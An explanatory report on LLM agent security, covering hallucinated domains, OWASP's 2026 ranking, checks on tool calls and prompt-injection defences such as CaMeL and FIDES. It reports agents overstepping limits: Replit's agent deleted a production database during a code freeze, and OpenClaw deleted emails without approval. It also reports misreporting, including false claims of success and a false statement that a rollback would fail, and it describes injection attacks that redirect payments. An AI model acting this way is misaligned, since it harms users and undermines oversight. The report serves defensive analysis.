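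*Phantom Squatting*, published in June 2026 by Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, covers far more addresses. The team sent 685,339 prompts about 913 brands to two small, inexpensive models from 2025 and collected 2.1 million addresses. About 250,000 of the invented domains were still unregistered. The team monitored the most attractive ones and reports that attackers registered some of them 18 to 51 days after the models produced them. One hosted a phishing kit that the attacker built with an AI coding assistant.

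The number of invented domains is weak evidence of how often models invent them in ordinary use, because the team designed its prompts to exploit known weaknesses in models. The timing also does not establish that the attackers got the names from a model, since a domain that combines a brand with a word such as "login" is an obvious choice for a phisher. The victim faces the same risk wherever the attacker got the idea.

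Checking whether an address responds has the same flaw as looking up a package, because an attacker's site responds too. Blocklists and reputation scores also fail at first, because a newly registered domain has no history. An agent that signs in to services or sends them data should take the services' addresses from the company's configuration.

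## What do recorded incidents show?

Most of the failure rates so far come from experiments, where researchers chose the conditions. Incident records cover what went wrong in real use, but only when someone noticed the problem and made it public.

OWASP first used such records in its *Top 10 for LLM Applications 2026*, published in August. Earlier editions relied entirely on practitioners' judgement. According to the security company ReversingLabs, which quotes the project's founder, Steve Wilson, OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and a database of harms involving AI. It then built classifiers to sort the records, but 1,075 of them (about 14%) had too little detail, which left 6,639.

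### OWASP's 2026 ranking

A vote among practitioners still determines three quarters of the ranking, and incident data determines one quarter. According to ReversingLabs, the project leaders said that one noisy year of data should not override the judgement of hundreds of people. They considered a quarter enough to change a risk's rank when the votes and the incidents disagree widely.

| Risk | 2025 rank | 2026 rank |
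|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 1 | 1 |
| Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 2 |
| Excessive agency | 6 | 3 |
| Supply chain | 3 | 4 |
| Data and model poisoning | 4 | 5 |
| Unbounded consumption | 10 | 6 |
| Misinformation | 9 | 7 |
| Hidden context exposure (formerly system prompt leakage) | 7 | 8 |
| Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | 9 |
| Improper output handling | 5 | 10 |

Unbounded consumption rose the most, by four places. It covers applications that let someone run up excessive computing costs. *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026*, by the security company Mend.io (2026), attributes the rise to the practitioners' votes. Excessive agency, which means a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs, rose three places, supported by both the votes and the incidents.

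The vote and the incident count differed most on misinformation. Voters placed it near the bottom, but it ranked near the top by number of incidents. It moved from ninth to seventh. By contrast, voters put prompt injection first, although the incident count alone would have left it outside the top ten.

OWASP can't have produced this order simply by averaging positions. Suppose prompt injection came first in the vote and eleventh by incident count, the best possible position outside the ten. Its weighted average would be

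¾ × 1 + ¼ × 11 = 3.5

According to Respan, the votes and the incidents agreed on sensitive information disclosure. If both ranked it second, its average rank would be 2, which would have put it first, ahead of prompt injection. OWASP therefore probably used a score that reflects how strongly people voted for each risk. Whatever the method, a risk's rank does not indicate how often it causes an incident.

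The 7,714 recorded incidents don't give a rate, because there is no matching count of the applications examined. Respan notes that OWASP's separate Top 10 for web applications draws on data covering more than 2.8 million applications. The compilers of that list can therefore compare the number of flaws with the number of applications examined. A risk may produce many incidents because it is hard to control, or because it affects a very common kind of application.

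### Prompt injection and the missing incidents

OWASP attributes the low count of prompt injection incidents to a "defense effect": "Teams fight injection hard, so fewer clean exploits reach a public database" (quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*). On this view, the count understates a risk that companies already spend a lot of money to reduce.

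Successful defences could explain the low number of incidents, but so could rare attacks or attacks that nobody reported. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need figures for blocked attempts, or a comparison between well-defended and poorly defended applications. Companies presumably also work hard to prevent leaks of sensitive information, yet recorded leaks still matched the voters' concern. If defences explain the low number, they would have to work much better against this risk than against leaks.

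Wilson told ReversingLabs that attackers are improving their injection techniques faster than models are getting better at detecting them. If so, better models can't be the main reason for the low count. Limits placed around the models might keep attacks from doing damage, or many successful attacks might never enter a public database.

Such gaps are likely. Vulnerability databases mainly list flaws in identifiable products, so that users can find out whether they need to install a fix. A listing is less useful when a planted instruction misled one company's private agent, and the company may repair its system without telling anyone. The victim may not even notice the attack. In EchoLeak, for example, the email included an instruction for Copilot not to mention the email.

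New legal duties may still leave some agent incidents unreported. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers of digital products to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting. *The hardest AI security problems ...* (Constantin, 2026) describes this duty as "aimed elsewhere". A company whose agent deletes the company's own files may have nothing to report under it.

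Classification could also lower the count. EchoLeak began with a prompt injection, disclosed sensitive information, and depended on an interface that handled the model's output badly. An invented package name that an attacker has registered could fall under misinformation or supply chain. If each incident is assigned only one category, based on its outcome, many prompt injections will count as leaks. An SC Media article produced with OWASP reports that the new guidance stresses how much the risks overlap.

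A separate public dataset, *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, shows how much such choices matter. Each entry can have several OWASP categories, and when duplicate reports are merged, the entry keeps all of their categories. The dataset also defines incidents much more broadly, including published vulnerabilities, attacks demonstrated by researchers, and findings from security tests as well as real attacks. It has an entry for each type of test in the scanner garak. A count of its prompt injections would therefore partly measure how many tests engineers had written, and could rise even if there were no new victims.

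The dataset uses the identifiers from OWASP's 2025 list, which can mislead readers who compare it with the 2026 list. LLM06 changed from excessive agency in 2025 to unbounded consumption in 2026.

### Wrong answers and unsafe handling

OWASP defines misinformation more broadly than hallucination. It covers any wrong output credible enough to influence a person, an automated process or an agent. Infosecurity Magazine lists ambiguous prompts and biased data as causes alongside hallucination.

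OWASP argues from the incidents that when a model's output drives a decision or a tool call, "a wrong answer turns into a ...", and that this happens more often than voters assumed. The incident count only partly supports this. It indicates that harm from wrong output is common among recorded incidents, but it doesn't show how many of these cases involved an agent, because the same category includes both a person who believed a chatbot and an agent that paid the wrong amount.

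The choice of databases probably affects this result too. A wrong answer usually involves no flaw that a vulnerability database would list, so many of these cases may have come from the database of AI harms. A different mix of the two sources could have moved misinformation up or down even if models were wrong just as often.

Mend.io says the incidents show that the most expensive failures involve no attacker. A count of incidents can't establish this because it doesn't include costs. In a hypothetical example from Invicti, a coding assistant reports a serious vulnerability that doesn't exist, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. That would count as one incident, as would the loss of a company's customer records.

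Improper output handling fell from fifth to tenth in OWASP's ranking even though OWASP widened the category. According to Respan, it now also covers insecure code that assistants write at scale. Invicti attributed the drop to the risks above it becoming more urgent, and Advait Patel, who created OWASP's DockSec tool, gave ReversingLabs the same explanation.

The rankings only partly fit that explanation. Improper output handling fell below hidden context exposure and vector weaknesses, even though each of those also dropped one place. Its low rank is consistent with the study by Wang and colleagues, who traced only 4.5% of known vulnerabilities in LLM projects to unvalidated output. But rare flaws can still be serious, as many of those that Ma and colleagues confirmed were.

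### Reading an agent's account of its own mistake

Individual cases can show how one mistaken step led to damage, which a ranking can't. None of the three cases below involved an attacker. Each combines wrong output with excessive agency, which OWASP defines by the damaging action, regardless of what made the model malfunction. The cases are also barely within the scope of OWASP's LLM list, which treats a model as a component of an application. OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. According to Respan, it advises people to read both because many real incidents fall between them.

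All three cases became known because users described them publicly, and two of those users already had large audiences. An employee whose agent deletes a folder has little reason to publish the details, and an employer may forbid it. These cases therefore show how such accidents can happen, but they can't be used to estimate how often they do.

In each of these incidents, the user asked the agent after the damage what had happened, and journalists widely quoted its explanation. A model generates such an explanation the same way it generates any other text. It can draw on the commands and results in its context, but it has no separate log of why it chose an action. If the context doesn't contain the reason, the model may supply a plausible one. The commands, the state of the files and the company's own statements are therefore better evidence than the agent's explanation.

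### Replit's agent and the production database

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, was building an application with Replit's coding agent and posting about it on X. On the ninth day, he reported that the agent had deleted the live application's database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly 1,200 companies. Lemkin had declared a code freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission.

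According to the agent, it saw empty query results, "panicked" and ran a database command without approval. If that is accurate, it falsely believed the database was empty or broken. This is possible, since an agent can easily misread an empty result, but the explanation rests on the agent's own account. The word "panicked" isn't further evidence, because people often describe mistakes that way and a model trained on their writing can reproduce the phrase.

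The agent also told Lemkin that a rollback could not restore the data. This statement is easier to show false, because Lemkin tried a rollback anyway and it worked. If Lemkin had accepted the agent's answer, the data loss could have become permanent.

The code freeze existed only as an instruction in the agent's context. The harness outside the model had no check to block destructive database commands during the freeze, and a more firmly worded instruction would not have added one.

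The damage was possible because the agent had write access to live data during development work. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed on X that the agent had deleted production data, so the evidence doesn't depend on the agent's own account. He said the deletion should never have been possible. He also announced that Replit would separate development databases from production ones and was working on a mode in which users could plan with the agent without letting it change anything.

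### Gemini CLI and the folder that wasn't there

The same month, product manager Anuraag Gupta was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent for the terminal, on a Windows computer. Gupta asked it to move the contents of a project folder into a new folder. The agent ran a command to create the new folder, continued as though it had succeeded, and issued commands to move the files. Afterwards, Gupta could find neither the new folder nor the files.

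The agent falsely believed that the destination folder existed. This was an unexpected transition, one of the situations in which Zhang and colleagues found that agents hallucinate. The agent suggested that the command to create the folder had probably failed without an error message, and that it had then misread the move commands as successful. It presented the first part as a guess, but the missing folder supports it, and Gupta could check that the folder was missing without relying on the agent.

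The loss of the files is not in doubt, but Gupta's reconstruction of how it happened is less certain. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that doesn't exist can instead rename the file to the folder's intended name. If the agent moved several files this way, each could have overwritten the one before, leaving only the last. But such a command can also fail, depending on the shell and how the command is written.

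Listing the parent folder after the first command would have exposed the mistake before any file moved. The harness could have listed the folder itself or refused to move files to an unconfirmed destination. The agent also had permission to move the only copy of the files. No separate deletion command was needed, so requiring approval only for deletions would not have helped.

### OpenClaw and the forgotten instruction

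Summer Yue, who worked on alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab, reported a similar accident in February 2026. Yue had connected the agent software OpenClaw to an email inbox and asked it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, but to do nothing until Yue approved. The agent began deleting emails without approval. Yue sent several messages from a phone telling it to stop. These had no effect, so Yue ran to the agent's host computer to shut it down.

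According to Yue, the real inbox was much larger than the test inbox on which the same procedure had worked. The conversation grew so long that the software had to shorten it, and the instruction to wait for approval was lost. Any harness that replaces earlier conversation with a summary carries this risk. If Yue is right, the agent was mistaken about what it was allowed to do. The emails were real and the agent may have read them correctly, but it proceeded as though nobody had asked it to wait.

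As in the Replit case, the only safeguard was a sentence in the context. If the harness had stored the approval rule separately and applied it to every deletion, shortening the conversation would not have removed it. The agent also had permission to delete messages, although its task only required it to read the inbox and write a list of suggested deletions.

When Yue later asked whether it remembered the instruction, the agent replied that it did and that it had violated the instruction. Yue's question had repeated the instruction, so the agent could have given the same answer even if the instruction had been missing from its context when it deleted the emails. Many readers nonetheless took the answer as a confession that the agent had knowingly disobeyed.

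## Can a check catch a bad output before the agent acts on it?

After the harness parses a tool call, it can check the call with ordinary code or a second model. A call can pass one kind of check and still be wrong, because each kind tests for something different. The table shows the results of five kinds of check on the invoice from O'Brien Paper, whose correct amount is €1,480.

| Check | What it establishes | An error it catches | An error it misses |
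|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | The call has the right form | The amount is text instead of a number | The amount is €1,840 |
| Lookup | A record exists | The account number belongs to no supplier | The account belongs to a different supplier |
| Business rule | A value agrees with an independent record | The call has €1,840 and the purchase order €1,480 | The purchase order is wrong too |
| Read-back | The action had its intended effect | The payment never went through | The service paid €1,840, as the call requested |
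| Model-based judge | Nothing for certain; it estimates whether a step follows from the context | The assistant pays a second invoice that nobody mentioned | The judge accepts the same planted account number as the agent |

A read-back comes too late to prevent the action it checks, but it can stop the agent from continuing as though a failed action had worked.

### Valid form

A harness can validate a finished call against a schema and reject it if it doesn't fit. Constrained decoding prevents the misfit in the first place. Software converts the schema into a grammar that determines which tokens may come next at each point in the output. If p(t) is the model's probability for token t, and A is the set of tokens the grammar allows, the model chooses its next token with probability

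p′(t) = p(t) / Σ p(a) if t is in A, and 0 otherwise

where the sum runs over every token a in A. PackMonitor does this with a list of package names. According to *ExtractBench* (2026), the structured-output modes of OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rely on constrained decoding.

Chavan (2026), in *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs*, tested five models with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on 14 tasks. Without constraints, 78.6% to 100% of each model's outputs fit the schema, and constrained decoding raised this to 100% for every model. It also fully corrected some errors. For example, two models that had written the prices on a receipt as text produced the correct numbers under the constraint.

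Other errors remained in valid output. One task required a web search and an email, but the smallest model produced only the search call. The schema required at least one call, so the output passed. Another model produced both calls, but the body of its email read "1. 2. 3. 4. 5."

Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, found a similar gap on a benchmark of tool calls. Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B already produced valid calls every time, and adding a schema left their accuracy at 55.5% and 54.5%. For Qwen3-8B, the schema raised the share of valid calls from 84.5% to 100%, but accuracy rose only from 52.0% to 57.5%. Verma suggests that the parser could now read some calls that had already been correct. The benchmark also included requests that no available function suited, and Mistral made a call anyway for 54% of them. A schema can't catch these errors because an unnecessary call,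 such as a payment, can still have a valid form.

A constraint can hide missing information, as the payment tool's mandatory amount field did. *ExtractBench* reports that accuracy can fall on complex schemas, where a model writing free text could have skipped a difficult field. If the payment schema allows an empty amount, the harness should block the payment when the amount is empty.

### Records that exist and agree

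The harness could catch an invented account number by looking it up in the company's supplier file. Checking only that the account exists at a bank would let a fraudster's account through, just as checking only that a package exists in a registry would let through a malicious package that someone has registered.

The harness can also check whether a value appears in the agent's history. *AgentLTL* (2026), a system for checking agents against formal rules, can require every entity in a final answer to appear in an earlier tool output. A similar rule for payment arguments would block an invented value such as the €1,840, which no tool returned. It would also block a correct total that the model had added up from several lines of an invoice. It gives no protection against planted text, so it would accept the fraudster's account number, which came from an email that a tool returned.

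A business rule compares the call with records that the email's author could not have influenced. The account number must match the one on file for O'Brien Paper, the amount must match the purchase order, and the invoice number must not appear among the invoices already paid. These checks would catch the planted account, the invented amount and a duplicate payment without requiring another model.

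The record has to stay independent of the agent. If the assistant can edit the supplier file, a planted instruction could make it change the account there first, and the payment would then match. Some bills, such as electricity, may have no purchase order to match, so the harness can only compare the amount with earlier bills. If O'Brien's invoices usually ranged from €1,000 to €2,000, that comparison would let €1,840 through.

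### Reading back the result

A read-back queries the system after an action and compares its state with what the action should have achieved. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) expresses this as a postcondition, a statement that must be true afterwards. Its example happens to be an invoice:

success = (the row exists) and (its invoice number matches the call) and (its amount matches the call)

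A check that only confirms the row exists would accept a record with the wrong amount. Developers have to write a postcondition for each kind of action, because the software can't infer one from the tool's interface. Some systems also take a while to show a change, so a check that runs too early may report that a successful payment failed, and an agent that retried could pay twice.

This postcondition compares the record with the call, so it would accept the €1,840 the agent requested. Read-backs catch execution failures, but the harness still needs a business rule to catch a wrong argument. Tests of generated code have a similar limit, since a program can pass every test and still do something the user didn't want.

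Requiring an agent to check its work before reporting success can make its reports much more accurate. *Done Is Not Correct* (2026) studied agents that used design software to build objects. Agents that worked in a single pass claimed to be done in 153 of 156 attempts, and 64.1% of those claims were correct. When the harness required agents to measure the object first, 96.0% of their claims were correct, although they made fewer claims. Silent failures, in which nothing warned the user of the mistake, fell from 22 to 5.

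The agent has to check the whole task as well as its individual steps. In *RUIBench* (2026), where coding agents controlled robots, Claude Code claimed success in 82.1% of the episodes it failed, and Codex in 70.9%. In a further test, telling the agent when an individual action had failed reduced the share of failed episodes in which it claimed success only from 87.5% to 81.2%. Similarly, an assistant could complete every tool call successfully and still pay the wrong invoice.

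Even a direct check of the goal can mislead if the result doesn't last. *Incident-Arena* (2026) describes a test in which agents had to repair a database while a process they could not reach restored the fault about once a second. In 11 of 17 runs, the agent reported that it had fixed the fault. Each of these agents had tried a write, which happened to succeed before the fault returned. On the ordinary version of the task, all 17 runs ended with a real repair and a correct report. Repeating the check after a delay would have exposed the fault.

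### Model-based judges

Some mistakes can't be caught by comparing the output with a record. If the user says "pay the invoice" and the assistant also pays an older one, both payments may match their purchase orders. Whether the user wanted the second payment depends on what the request meant. A developer can give a language model the request, the history and the proposed step, and have it estimate whether the step follows. This can catch errors that nobody wrote a rule for, but the model can also be wrong.

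Qiu and colleagues built HaluCheck to measure how well models detect hallucinations, including those in agent records. They took real records and had language models alter one turn in each, so that the agent acted on an unsupported assumption, made a faulty tool call or misread a result. In one altered record, a database returned 5 as an author's ID, but the agent reported 8. The models then adjusted the later turns to fit. The researchers kept only the altered records that three models all rated highly.

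The test set was balanced between altered and unaltered records. A correct verdict earned one point and "uncertain" earned half a point, so a judge that guessed at random or always answered "uncertain" would score about 50%. Of 14 models, GPT-5.4 was the most accurate on English agent records, at 72.36%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most accurate on Chinese ones, at 64.55%. The other 13 models scored between 45.55% and 54.90% in Chinese, close to guessing, yet models hardly ever chose "uncertain" on agent records. Faulty labels may explain a little of the weak Chinese results, because human reviewers confirmed only 84% of the Chinese alterations they inspected, compared with 92% of the English ones.

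AgentHallu, the January 2026 benchmark by Liu and colleagues, uses agents' real mistakes, unaltered. It has 693 records from seven agent frameworks, and 443 of them contain a hallucination that led to a wrong answer. Human annotators marked the step where each error began. Of the 13 models tested, GPT-5 was best at detecting whether a record contained a hallucination, with 70.6% accuracy. Finding the step where the error began was much harder. When models received the whole record at once, the best of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro, found the right step in 41.1% of the hallucinated records. For errors in tool use, the five proprietary models averaged 11.6%, compared with 7.2% for random choice.

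Liu and colleagues discarded every record on which four judge models fully agreed. This removed easy cases, so the scores probably understate how well judges do on ordinary records. It would also have removed any record with an error that misled all four models in the same way.

A judge in a running agent has to decide whether an output is bad before later steps reveal the consequences. One version of the AgentHallu test approximates this by giving the judge one step at a time and stopping when it reports a hallucination. GPT-5 found the right step in 42.7% of cases this way, compared with 32.7% when it saw the whole record at once, but it processed more than three times as many tokens. In the whole-record version, its accuracy fell from 40.3% on records of up to five steps to 23.9% on those with eleven or more.

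Developers have several ways to improve a judge, with uneven results:

- Reasoning before the verdict raised Qwen3-32B's F1 score for detection on AgentHallu from 51.8 to 58.6. F1 combines the share of errors a judge finds with the share of its alarms that are right. Its accuracy at finding the step rose only from 21.2% to 23.5%.
- Web search helped models detect false statements in HaluCheck's factual texts, generally more than reasoning did. Qiu and colleagues did not test search on agent records, where the evidence is usually a message or a tool result that no search engine holds.
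- Fine-tuning two Qwen3 models on 5,000 HaluCheck examples improved their scores on HaluCheck's own test but lowered them on AgentHallu. The models may have learned to recognise the inserted alterations rather than agents' own mistakes.

The difference between inserted and natural errors also affects the choice of a judge. Across the 14 models, accuracy on HaluCheck's English agent records correlated only weakly with accuracy on AgentHallu (0.17). The share of hallucinated records that a model flagged correlated much more strongly between the two benchmarks (0.87). A company that picks a judge by its HaluCheck accuracy may therefore not get the one that works best on its own agents.

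Judges can also mistake activity for success. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) tested them on AppWorld, a set of tasks in simulated personal apps where the final state of a database shows whether the agent succeeded. The best judge had an AUROC of 0.54 at spotting false reports of success, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation of false reports from true ones. The judges took long, complex sequences of actions as evidence that the agent had done the job, even when it had only read data and changed nothing, which a database query would have shown.

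Giving the judge model evidence from the tools helps. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), 6% to 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended in a confident fabrication. A second model that based its checks on the tools' structured outputs and told the agent what to correct reduced fabrication and increased correct recoveries.

### Why most alarms can be false

Half the records in HaluCheck's test contain an error, but most steps of a useful agent don't. As an illustration, suppose that 2% of an agent's steps are hallucinated and that a judge is right 72% of the time on both kinds of step. Out of 10,000 steps, 200 are hallucinated, and the judge flags 144 of them. It also flags 28% of the other 9,800 steps, which makes 2,744 false alarms. The share of alarms that are real is

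144 / (144 + 2,744) ≈ 5%

Among the steps the judge passes, about 0.8% are hallucinated, down from 2% without it. But a harness that blocked every flagged step would stop 29% of the agent's steps, and a person asked to approve each one would see 19 false alarms for every real error. For half the alarms to be real, the judge would have to wrongly flag only about 1.5% of correct steps while still catching 72% of hallucinations.

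Such a judge is more useful if an alarm triggers another check instead of stopping the agent. For example, a flagged payment could be checked against the purchase order, a comparison that takes almost no effort to repeat. The developer can also run the judge only on consequential steps, such as payments and deletions, where a false alarm does little harm compared with a missed error.

### Repeated sampling

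Before running a tool call, a harness can have the model generate it several times and check whether the versions agree. An amount the model made up may change between attempts. Kalai and colleagues' safeguard, in which a model abstains if two answers differ, is a simple version of this.

Comparing free text is harder, because two sentences can differ in wording and mean the same thing. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, sampled ten answers to each question and put two answers in the same group if each implied the other. They then measured how widely the answers were spread over the groups. In the simplest version, if p(g) is the share of answers in group g,

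semantic entropy = −Σ p(g) ln p(g)

If the assistant generates the amount ten times and gives €1,840 five times, €1,480 three times and €1,800 twice, the entropy is 1.03, and the harness could refuse to pay. If all ten amounts match, the entropy is zero. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted wrong answers with an average AUROC of 0.79, compared with 0.69 for a measure that ignored meaning.

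Semantic entropy detects answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. Farquhar and colleagues warn that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, for example because its training data contained a common mistake. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured this limit by separating errors that a model repeated in all 15 extra samples from errors that varied. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92 on the varying errors but 0.36 to 0.54 on the repeated ones, which is about chance or worse. Larger models made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) likewise found an AUROC of only 0.58 on questions about common misconceptions.

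Reasoning makes a model's wrong answers more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, switched reasoning on and off in two Qwen3 models, changing nothing else, and measured how often two wrong answers to the same problem matched. The rate rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, for instance from 38% to 51% for the 8-billion-parameter model on a set of mathematics problems. The models also made fewer errors with reasoning, and the number of problems on which fewer than half the answers were correct fell by a factor of 2.7, but agreement among the answers became weaker evidence that a particular answer was right.

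An agent's context can also cause consistent errors. If the email gives a fraudster's account number, or a summary of the conversation already contains the wrong amount, every sample starts from the same text and will probably copy the same value, leaving the entropy close to zero. Repeated sampling therefore works best in the case of the unopened PDF, where the model has nothing to copy.

### Errors that judge and agent share

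A judge model adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. Models from the same company chose the same wrong answer more often, and so did pairs of accurate models, even from different companies. When one model graded another, it marked wrong answers as correct if it would have given the same answers itself.

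Using a different model can still help. Tan and colleagues found that, of the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated an error, Llama-3.1-70B repeated the same error on only 9.6%. This is compatible with Kim and colleagues' 60%, which counts only questions that both models got wrong. Tan and colleagues also trained a detector on a second model's internal activations as it processed the first model's answers. Adding this detector improved the detection of repeated errors for all four models they tested. However, using a different kind of judge does not guarantee independent errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that specialised decision models and general language models made correlated errors when grading against a list of criteria.

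A shared context can cause shared errors too, but the evidence that reviewing work in a new session helps is mixed. *Cross-Context Review* (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 look for errors planted in documents, and reported that a second review found more of them in a fresh session than in the session that produced the document. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) re-analysed the experiment and found F1 scores of 28.6% for reviews in a fresh context and 27.1% in the original one, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

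The reason to separate the judge's context from the agent's is stronger when an attacker has planted text. If the judge reads the supplier's email, the instruction that misled the agent can mislead the judge too. Attackers who can keep rewording their text can defeat content filters, including those built on language models. A developer can instead give the judge only the user's request and the proposed call, much as Chrome's reviewing model works without the page's content. The judge could then flag a payment when the user had asked only for a summary, but it couldn't check whether €1,840 was the amount on the invoice.

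## Where should the boundary between trusted and untrusted parts run?

The output of any model that has read the supplier's email, whether agent or judge, deserves no more trust than the email itself. Passing that output through a second model doesn't make it safe. Willison (2023) warns in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants* that the first model's output can contain the original injection or a modified version of it.

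A prompt that tells the model to ignore instructions in emails makes attacks fail more often, but it is not a boundary. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a test of 272,000 attacks on 13 frontier models, in which every model sometimes followed planted instructions, with attack success rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even at 0.5%, an attacker who sent 200 emails would have a 63% chance of at least one success if the attempts were independent.

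Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, therefore propose a stricter rule. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, the system must make it impossible for that input to trigger any action that could harm the system or its surroundings.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a program with legitimate authority that is tricked into using it for someone who lacks that authority. Willison applies the term to the most dangerous form of prompt injection. For example, an assistant that reads a company's email may be able to order payments from the company's account, which the sender of an email can't do. If text planted in an email changes the account number on a payment, the payment service still receives a valid call from an authorised program, so there is no basis for refusing it.

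The payment service never receives the email, and the email has misled the model. Only the harness has information about both which text came from outside and which call the model proposed after reading it. *Where Agent Defenses Fail* (2026) makes the general point that what a check can enforce depends on the information available where it runs.

The harness can keep outside text away from the model that chooses actions, and it can restrict which outside values may enter a consequential call. The earliest design did only the first.

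### Two models with different powers

Willison's pattern divides the work between two models and a controller, which is ordinary software. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but never reads untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The controller stores the quarantined model's answers and gives the privileged model only their names. The invoice task would run like this:

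1. The privileged model asks for the latest email from O'Brien Paper, and the controller stores the email as `$VAR1`.
2. The privileged model asks for the amount and account number in `$VAR1`. The quarantined model finds them, and the controller stores them as `$VAR2` and `$VAR3`.
3. The privileged model proposes paying `$VAR2` to account `$VAR3`. The controller fills in the values and makes the call.

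An instruction in the email to forward the whole inbox now has no effect, because the only model that reads it can't send anything. Willison allows one exception to the separation. If the quarantined model chooses from a fixed set of categories, the controller can check that its answer is one of them and pass it on.

Willison called the solution "pretty bad". It makes assistants harder to build and less pleasant to use, and a single bug that lets outside text reach the privileged model undoes the protection. It also treats the user's own message as safe, even though someone could persuade the user to paste in hostile text.

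In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind identified another weakness in this pattern. The email can't change the plan, but it still supplies the account number. If that number belongs to a fraudster, the controller pays the fraudster, even though every step of the plan is what the employee asked for.

### A program written before the email is opened

Debenedetti and colleagues built CaMeL to close this gap. Willison (2025), in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, explains how it works. The privileged model sees only the user's request and writes a complete program in a restricted form of Python. For the invoice, the program might be:

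```
email = latest_email("O'Brien Paper")
bill = ask_quarantined("Find the amount and account", email)
pay("O'Brien Paper", bill.account, bill.amount)
```

A special interpreter runs the program and records which values each new value came from. It attaches tags, called capabilities, that list a value's sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it compares the tags with a policy. In Willison's example, the assistant may always fetch an email but must ask the user before sending one to an untrusted recipient.

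A similar policy for payments could require the account number to come from the company's supplier file. The interpreter would then stop the program above, because `bill.account` came from the email. A program that complies would look up the account itself:

```
supplier = find_supplier("O'Brien Paper")
pay("O'Brien Paper", supplier.account, bill.amount)
```

The name comes from the employee's request and the account from a stored record, so the email's author controls neither. But the amount comes from the email, so the harness has to compare it with the purchase order. Fixing the plan prevents extra actions, but the payment is safe only because its details match records that the email's author couldn't change.

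*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) explains that a fixed program guarantees that untrusted data can't add a new branch, though it can affect which existing branch runs. For example, if the program pays urgent invoices today and others on their due date, the author of an invoice email can get it paid today by writing "urgent" but can't add a second payment.

The guarantee also depends on the code that tracks the tags. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) tested CaMeL against planted data that imitated the separators between values, causing the quarantined model to extract the wrong values. These attacks succeeded 49.1% of the time without a defence and 25.0% with CaMeL's two models but no policies. Adding policies lowered the rate only to 23.1%, because the implementation dropped the tags when the quarantined model extracted a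 value. A strict mode, which also tracks indirect influence, stopped every attack.

Using Python makes programs easy for models to write but hard to analyse in advance. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) attributes this difficulty to features such as types that can change while the program runs, and recommends a language designed for security.

### Labels and how they combine

Information-flow control uses software to enforce rules about which labelled data may reach which sink. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, an agent planner that uses such rules. Unlike CaMeL, whose plan can't change in response to what a tool returns, a FIDES agent plans step by step. It may read outside text, but doing so restricts what it can do afterwards.

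Each piece of data has a label with two parts. The first is its integrity, which is T for trusted or U for untrusted. The second is the set R of people who may read it. When a model or tool derives something from two pieces of data, the result gets the combined label

(i₁, R₁) ⊔ (i₂, R₂) = (i₁ ⊔ i₂, R₁ ∩ R₂)

where T ⊔ T = T, and any combination that includes U gives U. Suppose Ana and the supplier may read the email, which is untrusted, while Ana and Ben may read the purchase order, which is trusted. A summary of both is untrusted, and only Ana may read it.

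The U label is a form of taint, a mark on untrusted data that carries over to whatever the system derives from it. Costa and colleagues assume that every part of a model's input may have influenced its answer, so they give the answer the combined label of everything in the context.

The harness checks the labels before it runs a tool. Write I(x) for the integrity of x and R(x) for its permitted readers. Two useful rules are

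allow pay(account, amount) only if I(context) ⊔ I(account) = T

allow send(recipients, text) only if recipients ⊆ R(text)

The first rule blocks a payment if untrusted text could have influenced either the decision to pay or the account number. It doesn't cover the amount, which is checked against the purchase order. The strictest rule that Costa and colleagues describe requires every argument to be trusted, so it would also reject an amount taken from the invoice. The second rule allows a message to go only to people who are allowed to read its contents, though an injection could still cause the agent to send one.

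FIDES stores a tool result in a variable whenever the result's label is more restrictive than the context's. If every result went straight into the context, one email would make the context untrusted and block all later payments. The planner can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, have a quarantined model query it, or read it and make the context untrusted.

FIDES can also restrict a quarantined model's answer to a type such as yes or no, and include the type in the label. A policy may then accept an untrusted yes or no where it would reject free text, because one bit can't carry an instruction. But if the model is asked whether an emailed invoice is due, the email's author can still decide when the company pays.

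### Six design patterns

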